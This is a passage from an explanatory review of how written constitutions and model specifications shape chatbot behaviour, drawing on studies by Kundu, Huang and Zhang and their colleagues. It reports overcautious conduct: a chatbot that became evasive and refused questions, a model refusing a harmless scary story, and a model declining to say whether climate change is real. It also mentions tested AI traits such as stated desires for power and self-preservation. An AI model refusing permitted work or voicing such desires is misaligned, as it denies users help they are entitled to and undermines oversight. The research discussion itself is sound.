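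1. Researchers write or generate questions on a subject, such as whether an AI wants power.
2. A model produces two answers to each question.
3. A second model receives the question, both answers and a principle, and estimates which answer fits the principle better.
4. The researchers use these judgments to train a preference model, which gives any answer a score.
5. They train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

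In step 3, the researchers convert the second model's estimates into a target for training:

target for A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B a probability of 0.2, the target for A is 0.75. The preference model therefore learns both which answer the principle favored and how strongly.

The written principle is used only at step 3, so a constitution that names children could have little effect on how a chatbot treats them if hardly any of the training questions involve a child. If many questions do involve children, the second model may judge the answers sensibly under a general principle about avoiding harm, even if the constitution doesn't mention them.

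If training draws evenly from 58 principles, each one guides about 1.7% of the comparisons, so a harm that appears in several principles gets more weight than a harm that appears in just one.

### Specific and general principles

Kundu and colleagues compared detailed principles with a general instruction to do what is best for humanity. They wrote principles against five traits in a chatbot's answers, including stated desires for power and self-preservation, and trained a preference model on those principles. They trained other preference models with the general instruction, then tested whether each model scored harmless answers higher than risky ones.

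The general instruction worked nearly as well for some traits. It did worst on answers in which an AI insisted on having its own identity, favoring the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity, so a model is less likely to infer that it should avoid the trait. This supports naming harms whose link to a general principle isn't obvious, which could include the energy a chatbot uses to write a poem.

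However, a preference model trained on the general instruction was better at recognizing ordinary harmful answers, such as toxic or illegal advice, than one trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Its training questions hadn't targeted those harms. The researchers also used the model, along with helpfulness data, to train a chatbot that human raters found nearly as harmless as one trained with principles against specific harms. A model can therefore apply a general principle well to harms that its developers didn't list.

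But the general constitution did touch on the tested traits. Several of its nine differently worded principles mentioned an AI's own interests or the danger it posed to humanity. The training questions also concerned troubling AI traits, including the original five. The experiment shows what happens when developers leave a harm out of the principles but still ask about it in training, whereas developers who overlook a domain entirely may leave it out of both.

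The general instruction worked well against the traits only in the largest of five preference models, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The next largest had 52 billion. Leading models have become far more capable since 2023, so this limit probably matters less for them, but it could still affect small models that run on a phone.

Some of the apparent safety also came from evasiveness. When the researchers trained a chatbot on the general instruction without data on helpfulness, it began to avoid questions after about 250 training steps. It scored very well on a measure of harmfulness because refusals rarely contain anything harmful. A test that only looks for harmful text would miss the failure when a chatbot refuses to help a teenager who asks what to do about an abusive parent.

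Kundu and colleagues warn that the general approach leaves the AI to decide what is good for humanity, which they call a "potentially huge problem". They expect its interpretation to depend on culture, language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal commentary, adds that the model may favor views common in its training data, and that this bias is hard to detect before release. If that data contains many discussions of privacy and few of data labelers, a general principle could leave the same gap as the principle documents.

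### A constitution written with the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project also trained a model on the constitution they wrote with members of the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275.

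The moderators also removed proposals that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as a rule that the AI should report crimes. They would probably have removed a proposal about the electricity used in data centers too, however many people supported it.

The researchers then sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and gave each statement a score for agreement across both:

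score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. One with 95% support in one group and 90% in the other scores 0.855 and passes, while one with 95% and 60% scores 0.57 and fails. This rule protects the smaller group from the larger one, but it also favors uncontroversial principles. The researchers had started the vote with 21 statements of their own. One gave priority to the needs of marginalized communities, but no principle in the final text does.

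The public constitution has 75 principles and Anthropic's has 58, but the researchers matched them so that each contains 95 distinct ideas, about half of which overlap. More than half of the public's principles encourage good behavior, while Anthropic's mostly discourage bad behavior.

The researchers trained one model on each text and kept everything else the same, including the data, settings and number of training steps, so the study is unusually useful for testing the effect of a text. The table shows which subjects each text names and what the researchers measured.

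| Subject | Public's text | Anthropic's text | Evidence from the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | Named | Not named | Less bias in the public's model |
| Children | Not named | Named | No separate score |
| Work | Slavery only | Slavery, and rights to work and rest | No separate score |
| Environment | Not named | Not named | An example question about climate change |
| Animals | Not named | Not named | An example question about dogfighting |
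| Military use | Not named | Not named | No separate score |

Under Anthropic's principle on children, the best response is the one that would be "most unobjectionable if shared with children". This standard applies to answers given to all users, and the principle doesn't cover how the model should treat a child who is using it.

The result for disability is the best evidence that naming a group helps. The researchers used a test called BBQ, which asks questions that the given information can't answer and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The public's model was less biased on all nine of the test's social dimensions, with a comparatively large reduction for disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's principle on accessibility for people with disabilities may be the reason.

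But bias also fell on physical appearance, one of the nine dimensions, even though neither constitution mentions it. The public's general principles on fairness and objectivity could explain much of the improvement, including some of that on disability.

The effect of specific wording is clearer in the models' answers to individual questions. The public's constitution includes a preference for the "least scary" response, and the model trained on it refused to write a very scary story about death, while the other model wrote one. Naming a harm can make a model refuse harmless requests.

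When asked whether to ban dogfights to the death, the public's model said yes and described the suffering involved, while the other model said it wasn't comfortable giving advice about animal cruelty. Neither model approved of dogfighting, even though the texts don't mention animals. Both texts do oppose cruelty, and both models had also learned from a great deal of other writing. When asked whether climate change is real, the public's model reported the scientific consensus and the other declined to judge. The public's emphasis on facts probably explains that difference better than any concern for the environment.

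These examples are illustrations, because the researchers wrote many of the prompts to bring out differences. The models performed almost the same on broader tests. They answered 72.3% and 72.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, and human raters found them about equally helpful. They differed by 22 points on a harmlessness rating, so raters would favor the higher-scoring model in about 53% of comparisons. The paper's text describes this as a small advantage for Anthropic's constitution, but its table labels the score "harmfulness", so it is unclear which model was rated less harmful.

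Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution. They also trained both models on the same harmful prompts, and suggest that prompts suited to the public's principles might have worked better. If few of the prompts they used involved disability, the experiment could have understated the effect of naming it.

Selecting principles statistically can also remove rare subjects. *C3AI* (2025) reduced Anthropic's 58 principles to 15 by analyzing 300 conversations from a harmlessness dataset, then used them to train a model. Judging by their short names, none of the 15 principles is about children, work or the environment. A principle about working hours is unlikely to look informative if few of the conversations concern work.

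### Conflicts and gaps in specifications

Even detailed specifications leave many decisions to the model. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. In one, a company asks about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, so the model has to weigh fairness against profit.

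The researchers collected answers from 12 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favoring it. They measured disagreement as follows:

D = the larger of the two standard deviations, one for each value

The researchers used a standard deviation of 1.5 as their threshold for high disagreement. Scores on a value would have that standard deviation if six of the 12 models scored 6 and the other six scored a neutral 3. More than 70,000 requests showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

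Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Three models from different companies judged the answers by majority vote. They found that all five OpenAI models' answers broke the spec for 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and 5.1% of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The researchers conclude that disagreement is a good way to find problems in a specification, because five different answers are unlikely to all break clear and consistent rules.

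But the judges often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.42, well below the levels human coders reached in several studies of principle documents. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, and a model provided it. OpenAI's o3 judged that the answer complied with the Spec because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the rules on accuracy. Some of the recorded violations may therefore reflect how a judge read the Spec. Several of the researchers also had ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, though they say they chose the Model Spec because no other detailed specification was public.

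Most of the problems the researchers describe come from principles that conflict or have several meanings. OpenAI's models were supposed to assume that users had good intentions and to avoid giving dangerous information, and some requests made it hard to do both. Naming more harms could make this worse. Ten principles form 45 pairs that might conflict, and an eleventh adds ten more. A new clause on the environment would need guidance on how to weigh it against a user's freedom to run a legal business.

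The study's findings on models' habits are more relevant to what happens when a document is silent. When guidance was unclear, models from the same company tended to favor the same values. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI models efficiency. For a few values, including business effectiveness and social equity, the differences between models didn't clearly follow company lines. Some models expressed business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as others. Zhang and colleagues suspect that developers paid less attention to these values in training.

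If the researchers are right, thin coverage of a harm in a specification makes models less consistent, but not necessarily worse. One model may handle a question about layoffs thoughtfully while another ignores the workers. The researchers acknowledge that differences between companies' models could come from the original training data instead of the specifications.

Searching for disagreement can miss harms that every model omits. If all 12 models helped plan a legal but severely polluting factory without mentioning the pollution, they would agree, and the method wouldn't flag the request. The researchers also drew the values for their test from a list of 3,307 that Claude had expressed in real conversations, so a concern that Claude seldom raises would be less likely to be included.

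### Tests in particular domains

Child safety is a useful comparison because company rules consistently name it. Zhang and colleagues found that all the models refused requests involving child grooming more often than other requests. This fits the idea that named harms get more careful treatment, but companies also add training data and filters for such serious harms, so a rule's wording may not be the cause.

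Models' responses also varied even when a rule named children. When a user asked for a meme that would attract teenagers to vaping, some models refused and others wrote one that encouraged teenagers to quit. Both responses avoid promoting vaping, and a rule that only forbids harm to minors doesn't settle which is better.

Researchers have also built tests for single domains. *MinorBench*, by Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025), measures whether models refuse unsuitable questions from children, and it found considerable variation among six models. The researchers also changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, so the test is more relevant to the effect of wording than most benchmarks are. But those instructions apply after training, so the results don't show how a clause in a specification would affect behavior.

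Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) developed a similar test for harm to animals in *What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* and found significant differences between leading models and between kinds of animal. A low score could reveal a problem worth fixing, but it can't show that a missing sentence about animals in a model's rules caused it, because the models also differ in their data, training and size.

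Gaps can also appear in instructions that a company's customers write. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examined the files that software developers use to instruct AI coding agents and compared them with Australia's AI ethics principles. The ethical statements in these files focused more on developers than on end users or society. An agent that follows them may protect a programmer's files without considering the people who will use the finished program. The study measured only what the instruction files contained, so it does not show whether the agents caused more harm.

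### Isolating the effect of an omission

These experiments are only weak evidence that omitting a domain makes a model handle it worse. They show more convincingly that changing a constitution can change a model's answers, and that specific principles give developers finer control. The effect of omitting labor, the environment, military use or children remains largely untested.

A direct test would train two models on constitutions that differ by a single clause, for example one on child users. Researchers would then test both models on requests from children and on unrelated requests, and calculate:

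effect = (child score with clause − child score without) − (other score with clause − other score without)

Suppose the model with the clause handles 90% of the children's requests well and the model without it handles 80%. On unrelated requests, they score 85% and 82%. The effect is (90 − 80) − (85 − 82), or 7 percentage points. Subtracting the second difference accounts for the possibility that one model is better overall, as the public's model was on every dimension of the bias test.

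Huang and colleagues came close to this design, but their two texts differed in about half of their concepts, so a result can't be attributed to any single clause. Researchers would also need to repeat the training several times, since two runs on the same text can produce slightly different models. They could add a third model whose constitution mentions only "vulnerable people", to test how much a general phrase changes behavior. Small models would be cheaper to train, but results from them might overstate the damage from an omission, because the small models that Kundu and colleagues tested were much worse at applying a general principle to traits it didn't name.
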